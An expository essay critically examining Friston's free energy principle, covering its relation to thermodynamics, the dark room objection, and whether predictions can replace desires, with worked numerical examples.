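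The distinction matters when β is not 1. If β were 0.5, the animal that smelled nothing would believe with probability 0.82 that food was near, which is between its prior of 0.9 and the posterior of 0.692. Under variational inference, this belief has an error of 0.041 nats, but under bounded rationality it is the best belief for an animal that can move only 0.031 nats from its prior. An experimenter who found that people changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence would therefore have to specify which free energy was meant before concluding that people were failing to minimise it.

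### Is surprise a physical energy?

Despite these differences, some work on the free energy principle proposes a closer link with thermodynamics. *Answering Schrödinger's question* claims that, from a physicist's point of view, surprise corresponds to thermodynamic potential energy, and that minimising variational free energy therefore entails minimising thermodynamic entropy.

Surprise corresponds to energy in a system at equilibrium, where higher-energy states are rarer, following the Boltzmann distribution. Away from equilibrium, the correspondence needs further assumptions. In *A variational approach to niche construction*, a paper on organisms that alter their surroundings, the correspondence depends on the system being ergodic (roughly, that watching one system for long enough reveals the probabilities of its states). The paper also acknowledges that the long-run distributions need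 not have the Boltzmann form, and it uses only the information-theoretic definition of entropy.

A shivering animal is a counterexample to the claim that lowering surprise lowers thermodynamic entropy. A mammal whose temperature has dropped to 35 °C is in a surprising state, and shivering its way back to 37 °C lowers the surprise. But the warming also raises the thermodynamic entropy of the water in its body, by about 27 joules per kelvin for each kilogram. Sengupta and colleagues explain that the entropy in Friston's theory measures how widely large-scale variables, such as body temperature, fluctuate over time. Thermodynamic entropy measures uncertainty about the microscopic states of the molecules.

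Kiefer cites a result by Friston and colleagues that, near a steady state, changes in surprise approximately equal changes in thermodynamic potential energy. Applying this result to a whole animal would require showing that the potential is a measurable energy, because −ln p can always be called a potential without adding any information to p.

### When sensory input stops

Sengupta and colleagues try to connect the two quantities through the complexity term of F, using what they call a complexity minimisation lemma. If sensory input stops for long enough, the agent has nothing left to predict, so accuracy no longer matters and F is lowest when complexity is zero. The belief then returns to the prior, which is 0.9 for the animal in the example. An undisturbed physical system that exchanges heat but no matter with its surroundings settles into equilibrium, where Helmholtz free energy is lowest.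 Complexity and Helmholtz free energy therefore reach their minimum together.

This works only if sensory input is the only thing keeping the system away from equilibrium. Someone floating in a dark, silent tank receives very little input, but their brain keeps burning glucose and stays far from equilibrium. Cutting off glucose and oxygen would bring the brain to equilibrium, but by then it would have no beliefs, not even prior ones. Sharing a minimum is in any case a weak relation, because two quantities can have their minimum in the same place and change quite differently everywhere else.

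Sengupta and colleagues also claim that an efficient brain will avoid needlessly complex representations because they waste information and energy. This could be true even if the two free energies have no deeper connection, but it depends on whether the brain really uses more energy for complex representations.

### The energy cost of computing

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that there is a physical limit on how efficiently anything can process information, because erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. That minimum equals the work needed to squeeze a single particle into half a box. Collell and Fauquet introduce the connection between knowledge and energy with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature who controls a trapdoor between two containers of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, until one container is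 hot enough to drive an engine, apparently without using any energy. The usual solution is that the demon has to record what it sees and eventually erase the records, which takes at least as much energy as the engine provides.

Landauer's limit is far too low to make the brain's energy use track its variational free energy. Revising the belief about food from 0.9 to 0.692 adds 0.164 nats of complexity. If each nat took kT of energy, the revision would take about 7 × 10⁻²² joules. A human brain uses about 20 joules a second, enough for more than 10²² such revisions. Sengupta and colleagues estimate that signalling uses 20–60% of the brain's energy, and the amount depends mainly on the electrical impulses that neurons send and the ions they have to pump back afterwards. Thermodynamics allows neurons to fire more when the brain is uncertain, which would make vague beliefs take more energy than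 precise ones, or to fire more when it is confident, which would do the opposite.

Kiefer works out how the brain would have to encode its beliefs for the two free energies to be the same. Populations of neurons would have to behave randomly and take up each configuration with a frequency equal to the probability the brain assigns to the state of the world that configuration represents. The physical energy of each configuration would also have to match −ln p(o, x) for that state. In the food example, part of the brain would itself be the two-level system and would spend 69.2% of its time in the lower level. Kiefer cites the physicist John Hopfield's observation that a neuron's probability of firing rises smoothly with the voltage across its membrane, which is a measure of potential energy.

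Equilibrium means death, which seems to rule this out, but Kiefer replies that a living brain is normally near a steady state, which it maintains by taking in energy as fast as it loses it. A stimulus adds energy, and the brain's physical free energy then falls, as it would on the way to equilibrium, but only until the brain returns to its steady state. Many learning algorithms likewise lower free energy only part of the way. This answers the objection but leaves the problem of separating the energy the brain loses in drawing an inference from the energy it constantly loses in staying alive.

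Scale is a harder problem for Kiefer's hypothesis. At body temperature, a difference of one nat has to correspond to about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A single nerve impulse uses hundreds of millions of ATP molecules, each of which supplies around 20 kT, so the energy of whole impulses cannot encode the probabilities. Something much smaller would have to encode them, such as the proteins that open and close to let ions through the membrane. One could instead replace physical temperature with an "effective temperature" that describes how noisy the neurons are. The equations would still work, but the result would no longer be a Helmholtz free energy, because it would not limit how much work anyone could extract.

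More recent work has developed the mathematical connection further than the physical one. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* uses maximum caliber, which applies the principle of maximum entropy to a system's whole history instead of its state at one moment. It argues that active inference, the framework in which perception and action both reduce free energy, is the mathematical dual of this method for systems that move under both steady forces and random jolts. That brings active inference closer to free energy from constraints, where the known average need not be an energy. The paper suggests that a thermodynamic approach might one day predict measurable quantities, such as the ratio of ATP to its spent form, ADP, in particular regions of the brain. A successful prediction would be much better evidence of a physical link than a correspondence between formulas, which the recipe for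 the two-level system produces for any model and any observation.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) object that calculating either free energy requires a complete list of the states that the system or its surroundings could be in. Physicists can write such a list for a gas, but Chollat-Namy and Montévil argue that biologists cannot write one for living things, which keep developing new forms of organisation. In their view, entropy involves both a local tendency to produce variation and a global tendency towards uniformity and stability, and living systems balance the two. An organism that becomes partly disorganised can reorganise itself in a way that nobody could have listed beforehand. If they are right, minimising a free energy might explain how an organism maintains its existing order, but not how new kinds of order arise.

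## Friston and Stephan's account of an agent

Helmholtz's theory of perception starts with a brain that has to work out what is in front of it, whereas Friston and Stephan start with an organism that has to stay intact, and treat perception as one result of how it does so. They argue that an adaptive system keeps itself within certain bounds, and that to do this it has to avoid exchanges with its environment that are improbable for it. The system cannot directly measure how improbable an exchange is (its surprise), but it can measure free energy, which is never less than surprise. They conclude that the system must keep its free energy low, through perception or action.

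### Snowflakes, birds and salmon

According to *“Feature Detection” vs. “Predictive Coding” Models of Plant Behavior*, which applies Friston's ideas to plants, Friston and Stephan illustrate the first step by comparing a bird with a snowflake. Both have a physical structure that lasts only under certain conditions. A snowflake melts when it falls into warmer air. A bird tolerates a much wider range of conditions and can fly elsewhere if they become too harsh. *Schrödinger’s What is Life?* describes another of Friston's examples, a snowflake with wings. By flying, it could keep to "a domain of parameter space that is far from phase-boundaries", meaning air that is well below freezing. Its movements would have to depend on the temperature, because a snowflake that flapped its wings at random would eventually melt.

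Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) point out in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* that Friston and Stephan distinguish living things from other self-organising systems by their ability to change their relationship with the environment. The first step in Friston and Stephan's argument is therefore partly a definition, since a system that drifted out of its bounds without resisting would not count as adaptive. A stone stays within its bounds for much longer than a bird, but the argument does not apply to it because it does nothing to stay there.

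Whether real organisms are adaptive in this sense is an empirical question. *Answering Schrödinger's question* gives natural selection as a reason to expect that they are, since it favoured systems that could avoid disruptive internal changes over those that could not. But selection favours survival only as far as it helps reproduction. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river to spawn and dies soon afterwards. We could say this behaviour is within the salmon's bounds because it is typical of salmon, but then the bounds are defined by what salmon do, so they can't explain it.

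### From bounds to probabilities

The second step expresses these bounds as probabilities. If we recorded an animal's condition and location many times, we could count how often each state occurs. A human's body temperature would nearly always be close to 37 °C, so a reading of 37 °C has low surprise and one of 10 °C has very high surprise. Bruineberg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to places. For a whale, being in the deep sea has low surprise and being on the shore has high surprise, while the reverse is true for humans.

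Suppose, for example, that a person's temperature follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Compared with 37 °C, a temperature of 38 °C carries 2 nats more surprise, and a fever of 39.8 °C carries nearly 16 nats more.

An animal that keeps its average surprise low also keeps the entropy of its states low, provided that surprise averaged over time equals entropy. *A tale of two densities* points out that this holds only if the system is roughly ergodic, and describes the assumption as mild. The assumption is mild for the temperature of a healthy adult over a few months, but not for an animal's whole life, because a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly never returns to the states that used to be typical of it, and every animal eventually dies.

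Low entropy is also not enough to keep anything alive. A corpse in a cold store has a steadier temperature than any living person. Its temperature is surprising only relative to the distribution for living humans, so anyone making the argument must first specify which distribution counts.

### Moving until there is a smell of food

The third step is that a real agent can calculate free energy but not surprise, as Friston and colleagues stressed in 2009. Perception lowers free energy until it equals or nearly equals surprise, and action has to lower the surprise itself.

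The animal that expected food to be near and smelled nothing has revised its belief, bringing F down to 1.347 nats, all of it surprise. So it walks on, sniffs again and smells food. Suppose that in the new place its model again starts with a probability of 0.9 that food is near.

| Stage | Belief that food is near | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smells nothing | 0.9 | 0 | −1.471 | 1.471 |
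| Revises its belief | 0.692 | 0.164 | −1.183 | 1.347 |
| Moves and smells food | 0.692 | 0.164 | −0.650 | 0.814 |
| Revises its belief again | 0.973 | 0.040 | −0.261 | 0.301 |

Moving reduces F by 0.533 nats, entirely by improving accuracy. Complexity stays the same because moving changes what the animal smells, but not its belief or its prior. An action can therefore lower F only by bringing in observations that the current belief predicts better. Friston (2010), in *The free-energy principle: a unified brain theory?*, compares this to feeling our way in the dark, when we anticipate what we will touch next and then try to confirm it. The animal then revises its belief a second time, which reduces F by another 0.513 nats, to 0.301, the surprise of smelling food.

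F measures how well a belief fits an observation that the animal already has, so it does not determine which way the animal should walk. Some tasks avoid this difficulty. Friston's 2010 article includes a simulation of a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. The agent's model contains the false belief that an elastic band pulls the finger towards the target whenever the target lights up, so the model predicts the joint angles of an arm that is already on its way. The simulated motor commands move the arm to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual angles, and the finger reaches the target quickly and smoothly. The error gives the direction of movement, since an elbow that is less bent than predicted should bend more. An absence of smell gives no direction, so an animal looking for food also needs predictions about what it would smell in places it has not yet visited.

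### Two kinds of surprise

Friston and Stephan define free energy as a bound on the surprise of a system's exchange with the environment "under expectations encoded by its state or configuration", which means surprise under the system's own model. The first two steps of their argument, however, are about states that are improbable for a certain kind of creature, so the conclusion follows only if the creature's model also assigns those states low probability.

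Bruineberg and colleagues call the second kind *embodied surprise*. It depends on a distribution that the animal's body determines, for instance through the temperature at which its enzymes work best. The animal has no access to this distribution. In their example, a person's internal regulation aims at 38 °C when the body needs 37 °C. If we use the Gaussian distribution from before and assume that regulation is just as precise, this person's average surprise is 0.73 nats under their own model, but their average embodied surprise is 2.73 nats. The difference of 2 nats is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and it remains as long as the person's regulation aims at 38 °C.

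Bruineberg and colleagues nevertheless describe free energy as an upper bound on embodied surprise, which the mathematics does not guarantee. Free energy cannot fall below surprise under the model that defines it, but it can fall well below embodied surprise if the model is wrong. For instance, in another of their examples, someone with a temperature of 39.8 °C could adjust their internal dynamics until they expected that temperature, but they would soon die. They need to lower their temperature, for example by seeing a doctor.

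Suppose that the animal in the food example comes to believe, after many failed searches, that food is near with a probability of only 0.1. The probability of smelling nothing is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and its surprise is 0.301 nats, the same as the surprise of smelling food when the animal was optimistic. The animal is starving, but learning has removed the pressure to act because its free energy is now as low as it was when it found food.

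Friston's solution is that evolution supplies some of the expectations. In the 2010 article, he argues that animals inherit priors through their genes, and that natural selection can bring these priors into line with the states in which animals of that kind thrive. This empirical claim is plausible, since animals that expected to starve would have left few offspring. But the match between priors and those states depends on the environment staying similar to the one in which the animals evolved. For example, newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which leads them to the sea on a dark beach but can lead them to a road on a developed coast. If one describes this behaviour as an expectation of brightness, a hatchling that crawls towards a street lamp is fulfilling its expectation while its embodied surprise rises.

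Inherited priors also have to persist despite contrary evidence. Bruineberg and colleagues compare the brain to a crooked scientist who is committed in advance to the theory "I am alive" and manipulates experiments until they confirm it. Someone who trips on the stairs might predict that they are about to break their neck. To survive, they have to treat this outcome as unlikely and try to regain their balance. The formula for F does not specify which expectations should persist in this way and which should change with experience.

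One can also close the gap between embodied surprise and surprise under the model by defining the "model" as the distribution of states that the creature actually settles into, as a later proof from stochastic dynamics does. The two kinds of surprise then cannot differ, but the word "model" means little more than a record of where the creature tends to be. The gap also raises the question, debated by Thornton, Friston and Clark, of why animals that avoid surprise do not stay in a dark room.

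### An agent that is a model

Friston and Stephan conclude that a system's state and structure encode an implicit, probabilistic model of its environment. In a brain, the activity of neurons at a given moment would encode the current belief q, while longer-lasting features, such as the connections between neurons, would determine the generative model p. If the animal keeps walking when it smells nothing and stops when it smells food, one can describe it as expecting food to be near, even if no part of it stores the number 0.9.

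Friston has since made the stronger claim that an agent is a model of its world, rather than having one. Bruineberg and colleagues interpret this modestly, to mean that the agent's body and skills complement its surroundings, and that the agent and surroundings together tend towards a stable relationship. They illustrate this with the seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens's observation that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam gradually synchronise. Each clock moves the beam slightly, and the beam moves the other clock. Once they are synchronised, the state of one predicts the state of the other. One could say that each clock has inferred the other's state and is a model of the other, but the mechanics of the beam fully explain what happens without appealing to inference.

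The clocks show how little this kind of modelling requires. It is also symmetrical, since if an animal is a model of its surroundings because the two fit together, the surroundings are equally a model of the animal. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this symmetry because they think that perception consists in being ready to act and does not require the brain to reconstruct the outside world. The symmetry is less welcome to anyone who hopes to infer from animals' survival that their brains contain representations of the causes of their sensations.

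For brains, Friston and Stephan suggest something more demanding: the cortex uses a hierarchical model, in which beliefs at a higher level supply the priors for the level below. Statisticians call this method *empirical Bayes*. It could explain how the viewer of the picture frame knows whether to start with a probability of 0.2 for a slanted frame, as in a house, or 0.5, as in a ship's cabin. Suppose the viewer has just woken up and thinks each setting is equally likely. The prior probability of a slanted frame is then 0.35. The "slanted" pattern has a probability of 0.35 on a ship and 0.20 in a house, so seeing it raises the probability of being on a ship from 0.5 to 0.64. The viewer now gives the next frame a 0.39 probability of being slanted.

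Friston claimed in 2010 that hierarchical models answer the objection that Bayesian theories never explain where priors come from, but they answer it only for the lower levels. At the top level, the viewer still needs a prior for ships and houses, which has to come from outside the inference, for example from earlier learning or evolution.

### One quantity at several speeds

Friston's 2010 review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* presented the account to a much wider audience of neuroscientists. The argument is largely the same as in 2007: the long-term requirement to stay within bounds becomes a short-term requirement to avoid surprise, which an agent can meet by minimising free energy. Friston also tries to show that many existing theories of the brain describe different ways of minimising this same quantity, over different periods.

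Perception is the fastest of these processes. The activity of neurons changes within a fraction of a second as the brain settles on a belief about the current state of the world. In one of the review's simulations, an artificial bird listening to a song takes about 600 milliseconds to identify the two hidden variables that generate it.

Attention changes how much weight the brain gives to each prediction error. Friston proposes that the brain adjusts these weights by changing how strongly certain neurons respond to their input, perhaps using chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine. Attending to something would then mean treating the signals from it as precise.

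Learning is slower and changes the strength of connections. A connection grows stronger when activity on one side of it regularly coincides with a prediction error on the other, so the brain predicts better next time. Friston relates this to a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, often summarised as "cells that fire together wire together". Friston concedes the match is inexact, because his own rule depends on prediction errors as well as activity.

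Over generations, natural selection changes the model itself, including the priors with which an animal is born. The claim that a single quantity drives every process is weakest here, because selection acts only on differences in survival and reproduction, whereas perception, attention and learning could all follow the slope of F within one brain. Selection behaves as if it lowered free energy averaged over a lifetime only if animals with lower average free energy leave more offspring. The starving pessimist from the food example is a counterexample, since it has low free energy but would leave no offspring.

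The review opens by stating the principle more broadly than in 2007: any self-organising system at equilibrium with its environment must minimise its free energy. "Equilibrium" here has to mean a statistical balance, in which the system keeps returning to the same states, not thermal equilibrium. Friston also writes that living things somehow violate the fluctuation theorem, which extends the second law of thermodynamics to small systems. They don't need to, because an animal keeps itself in order by taking in food and releasing heat and waste.

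The word "must" is also ambiguous. It can describe what follows by definition, if a system counts as adaptive only when it keeps to its typical states, or what a particular animal has to do to survive and may fail to do. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, note that people have called the free energy principle a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative.

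Friston writes that if the principle only brings together established theories, it probably has little to offer for the future. He hopes it will help settle open disputes, such as whether dopamine signals surprise in general or just errors in predicting reward.

### Value as negative surprise

The most ambitious part of the synthesis is Friston's proposal that value is negative surprise, which means that a valuable state is one the agent expects to visit often. He applies this to value in two senses. In economics, an option's value to someone is its expected utility. In *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, a state's value is the reward an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards.

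He reaches this result by assuming that the best way to behave is always to move in the direction in which value increases fastest. Suppose that a creature does this while random disturbances push it off course. It will spend most of its time near the peaks of value. By a standard result about random motion, the long-run probability p of finding it in a state with value V is proportional to exp(V / Γ), where Γ is the strength of the disturbances. Taking logarithms gives

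V = Γ ln p + a constant.

Value is therefore negative surprise, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. For the optimistic animal, with Γ equal to 1, smelling food is worth 1.347 − 0.301 = 1.046 nats more than smelling nothing. Because surprise never exceeds free energy, minimising free energy also limits cost. Friston concludes that this explains why agents must minimise expected cost. Genes could also specify the priors, so one generation could pass on to the next what is worth pursuing.

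The derivation works only for creatures that can always move straight towards higher value. Other creatures may often have to pass through bad states to reach good ones, and good states may be rare for reasons unrelated to how good they are. For example, a two-week holiday takes up about 4% of a year, while commuting for two hours on each of 230 working days takes up about 5%. If frequency determined value, the commute would be worth more than the holiday. An economist would conclude the opposite by observing which one a person chooses when both are available.

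A similar difficulty arises when Friston extends the idea to evolution. He equates the evolutionary value of a phenotype (an organism's observable characteristics) with the negative entropy of its states. Giant pandas eat almost nothing but bamboo and live in a few mountain ranges, whereas rats eat nearly anything and live almost everywhere. Pandas would seem to have the lower entropy, and so the higher evolutionary value, yet rats are far more numerous.

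Friston could reply that p is the probability an agent's model assigns to an event, not how often the event actually happens. A person might then have a strong prior for being on holiday and find every day at work mildly surprising. This preserves the equation between value and negative surprise, but the prior now has the same role as utility in economics. A researcher would have to infer people's priors from their choices, just as economists infer what people want.

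## Expectations in place of desires, and the dark room objection

Economists and psychologists usually explain an action by combining a desire with a belief. A thirsty woman goes to the kitchen because she wants water and believes there is some there. Friston uses only expectations. On his account, she expects to be drinking, her sensations don't match, and she removes the mismatch by getting a drink. The philosopher Andy Clark, quoted in Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), describes the desire for a glass of water as "a prediction that I am drinking a glass of water now".

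Friston explains single movements in the same way, as with the simulated arm that moved to match its predicted joint angles. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes how reflexes move a living body to match its predictions. An agent therefore seeks whatever its model makes probable. Some defenders call this a "desert landscape", a picture of the mind without goals, drives or rewards. Much of the debate is about *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain works by minimising prediction error. These theories usually share Friston's account of action, so they face the same objections.

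### The dark room

If agents act only to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there until they die, because the sensory input there never changes and so is perfectly predictable. Animals explore, play and look for mates instead, so something other than minimising surprise must drive at least some of what they do.

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to David Mumford. In 1992, Mumford compared the state the cortex strives for to nirvana, in which new stimuli hardly cause a ripple. He did not mean this as a criticism.

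Hunger is predictable, so it doesn't easily explain why an agent would leave the dark room. Sun and Firestone quote Klein's remark that, lying with his eyes shut, he could predict perfectly well that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. An answer to the objection has to show why minimising surprise would make him get up.

In 2012 Friston, Thornton and Clark debated the problem in a written dialogue. Thornton posed a dilemma based on the fact that surprise depends on how an agent assigns probabilities. If the probabilities only record how often each sensation occurs, the dark room is the best place to be. If the agent may interpret its sensations in any way, it can avoid the dark room, but then any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation and the theory is true by definition.

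Friston replied that the objection rests on confusing the entropy of sensory input with surprise under a model. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.02 to finding herself in total darkness while awake. Her input in a dark room never varies, so its entropy is zero, but her surprise at every moment is 3.91 nats. Friston pointed out that some animals evolved in caves and do expect darkness. If such an animal expected it with probability 0.98, its surprise would be only 0.02 nats.

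This deals with the dark room, but a similar problem arises with more comfortable rooms. Suppose the person expects to spend 40% of her waking hours at home, 30% at work, 28% outdoors and 2% in the dark. If she follows this pattern, her average surprise is 1.16 nats. If she never leaves home, it is 0.92, because home is the most probable place at any given moment. Friston answers that a model of a changing world must include wandering from state to state. Suppose that, after a whole day at home, her model gives staying in for another hour a probability of only 0.1. Staying in then has a surprise of 2.30 nats and going out 0.11, so she goes out, but only because we built that expectation into her model.

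### Four robots and a pink elephant

Thornton made the same complaint by imagining four camera robots at a football match. Each receives an image with a patch of pink in the top right corner and acts to reduce its surprise.

One robot calculates the probability of each colour from the way light falls on solid objects. It finds pink rather unlikely, moves to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. Another uses the statistics of the image itself, finds nothing improbable about a blob and does nothing. A third expects every surface to have a texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The last understands football, realises there is a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

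Clark thought natural selection would limit the choice of measure of surprise, since robots with unsuitable measures would not survive. Friston went further and claimed that each environment has one model with the lowest average free energy, so the principle could in theory specify the environment's best inhabitant. Clark objected that many species share a wood, each adapted in its own way, and that nothing in the theory determines the task or the period over which to compare them. Friston answered that the task is to minimise free energy over time.

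By that standard, the robot that does nothing performs very well because its surprise is already very low, but anyone who wanted footage of the match would scrap it. Selection that favours good footage can produce a good camera robot, but then the quality of the footage, rather than low surprise, determines which expectations survive.

### Two ways to stop being surprised

Friston's reply also assumes that an agent keeps its expectations. But the starving animal that had stopped expecting food was no more surprised to smell nothing than the hopeful animal was to smell food.

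The comparison also holds over many sniffs. Suppose food is always near in a rich place, where the animal smells it 80% of the time, and always far in a barren place, where it does so 20% of the time. The animal's average surprise per sniff is then as follows.

| Expectation that food is near | In the barren place | In the rich place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.138 | 0.510 |
| 0.1 | 0.510 | 1.138 |

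A hopeful animal in the barren place can reduce its surprise to 0.510 either by walking to the rich place or by giving up hope. Giving up is probably quicker, since the animal may sniff many more times without smelling anything on the way. Sun and Firestone similarly argue that it may be easier to stop expecting a drink than to find one.

Free energy therefore does not favour eating over lowering expectations. To make the animal look for food, we have to hold fixed its expectation of being fed, but let its belief about where food is change. If the animal sniffs three times in one spot and smells nothing each time, Bayes' rule lowers its belief that food is near from 0.9 to 0.69, then 0.36, then 0.12. This belief has to fall so that the animal will try somewhere else. If its expectation of being fed fell too, it would have no reason to keep looking.

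### What could hold an expectation fixed?

Bodily set points are the best candidates for expectations that could replace desires. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, a reply to the dark room objection, gives aversion to low blood sugar and to dehydration as examples of priors that natural selection could have supplied. A physiologist can measure some set points independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. For instance, one could cool an animal, record the body temperature at which it starts to shiver, and use the result to predict when it will leave a cold room. The set point does explain the behaviour, but calling it an expectation adds nothing to the explanation.

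Set points do not account for most of what people do. In a later article, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that supplies everything the body needs. They doubt that anyone would stay. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply to the original dark room objection. They argue that agents leave the room to gather information that will reduce surprise later. This answer depends on agents planning ahead. Sun and Firestone object that people also replay favourite songs, from which they learn almost nothing.

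Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, is more sympathetic to Friston but agrees that bodily needs are not enough, since people skip dinner to finish a paper. He argues that the expectations behind action have to describe a good world, not the actual one, so learning the statistics of the actual world would not produce them. He suggests that children acquire them from parents and teachers, who set up situations in which things go as they should.

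Friston and two colleagues did something similar in a 2009 simulation. They first showed an agent the correct sequence of movements while it had no control, then let it act so that it would reproduce what it had learned to expect. This explains how the agent got its expectations, but the researchers chose that demonstration because they wanted the agent to reach the goal, just as parents choose what to show a child. The agent needs no desires of its own because its teachers' desires have already shaped what it expects.

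Schwarz objects to treating evolution, which has no desires, as the source of these expectations, because what is typical of a species often differs from what its members seek. Many insects have thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die young, yet the offspring do not try to die. Animals also seek to mate, although matings are often extremely rare. Evolution should favour expectations that promote reproduction, whether or not they are accurate. An inherited "expectation" of mating would then be a probability far above the true frequency, and it would persist because it leads the animal to mate. Most biologists would call such an expectation a drive. Klein adds that an animal can exist without being well adapted, since a change in the environment could make it sterile without killing it.

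### Explanation or relabelling

Sun and Firestone compare the appeal to fixed expectations with a defence of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reward and punishment. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and imitate the sounds of cars although nobody rewards them. B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist, answered that they reward themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone argue that one could similarly say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still.

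Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that ordinary psychology has the same fault, since it is no more informative to say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. This is fair, but it shows only that the two accounts are equally weak when someone invents the desire or the expectation after seeing the behaviour. They also claim that once a researcher specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else follows, including how it will act and when it will change its mind. If so, the account explains behaviour whenever the researcher can find the initial expectations without looking at that behaviour. This is possible for shivering, but nobody has shown how to do it for dancing.

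Van de Cruys and colleagues call the expectations that drive action "optimistic predictions". Sun and Firestone object that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's might be a feast. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which dismisses the dark room objection, also rejects the label, because an agent that sought out dark rooms would count as optimistic too. Dropping the word would avoid the circularity of appealing to the desires that expectations are meant to replace, but it would not explain why only some predictions drive action.

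### Beliefs answer to the world, desires do not

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man fills a basket from a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he takes. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's.

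In Friston's account, the same predictions serve as both beliefs and desires. Precision, the weight that the brain gives to a signal, determines which role a prediction plays. When a prediction has high precision compared with the sensory evidence, the agent acts to make the prediction true. When the evidence has higher precision, the agent revises the prediction. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that precision is zero-sum, so more weight on the prediction means less on the evidence. A state that works as a desire therefore can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence.

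Suppose someone's hand is 30 centimetres from a mug, and the prediction that it is already at the mug has nine times the precision of the sensory evidence. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives an estimate that the hand has already travelled 27 centimetres, before it has moved at all. If someone then knocks the arm back by 10 centimetres, the estimate moves by only 1 centimetre. But people do notice and correct for such disturbances while reaching, which is hard to do without knowing where the hand is. Schwarz raises the same difficulty with a slice of pizza. If he had to represent the slice as already in his mouth in order to reach for it, he could not easily find it on the plate.

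One could avoid this by keeping the goal at one level of the brain's hierarchy and the estimate of the hand's position at another. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they argue that the distinction must exist somewhere. They also cite evidence from addiction, where people can expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Liking and wanting seem to have separate mechanisms. Friston could attribute the compulsion to a very precise prediction of taking the drug, so this evidence does not refute him. But it does show that the prediction that moves people can differ from their prediction of how much they will enjoy the result.

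### Stubborn predictions

Some defenders therefore say that the predictions behind action are "stubborn", meaning that they resist contrary evidence. Klein has argued that they would have to be both stubborn and flexible. For thirst to make someone drink, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must persist through long periods of thirst without water. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she must give the prediction up at once. One could add exceptions for contaminated water, fasts and hunger strikes, but knowledge of hunger strikes isn't innate, and the list of exceptions would never end. If her desires were separate from her beliefs, she would only have to stop wanting this water, and could keep her other beliefs.

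Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that precision is adjustable. Evolution gives some bodily predictions high precision, while habits and other people's expectations can raise the precision of others. In a hunger striker, a political commitment temporarily has higher precision than the predictions about food. A child who thinks of herself as brilliant at maths may work to make this true, but after enough bad results she revises her view of herself, and what was a goal becomes an ordinary belief. Clark defends a similar view in *Beyond desire?*, where desires are webs of prior "beliefs". *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) discusses the idea that the brain gives certain predictions priority.

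This describes the hunger striker well enough, but it still has to explain what sets the precision. Junker and colleagues point out that if the agent adjusts precision to suit its purposes, the account reintroduces desire and relies on something like a second agent inside the first. If precision depends on evidence, it should fall when a prediction keeps failing. Yet thirst usually gets stronger the longer someone goes without water. Defenders can reply that dehydration makes the error larger, but the precision must still stay high while the error grows.

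Predictions that people hope to prove wrong cause more trouble for the theory. In one of Sun and Firestone's examples, someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make her drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues have a possible answer. They hold that precise predictions about the body's own movements have a special power to start actions, and her prediction about the evening need not be of that kind. But then some predictions move her to act and others only inform her, and the theory was supposed to remove that distinction. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and the brain, argues that the two ways of removing a mismatch need different algorithms.

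### Preferences that learning leaves alone

Junker and colleagues think Friston's later models restore the distinction. In these models, which date from 2015, an agent chooses between plans by comparing each plan's predicted outcomes with a separate distribution over preferred outcomes. For example, an agent might prefer to see red but live in a place where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Evidence about its surroundings does not change this preference, which guides what the agent does, so Junker and colleagues conclude that the preference works as a desire. Friston and colleagues describe such preferences as prior beliefs about what the agent will observe, but in this literature "belief" means any probability distribution, whichever direction of fit it has.

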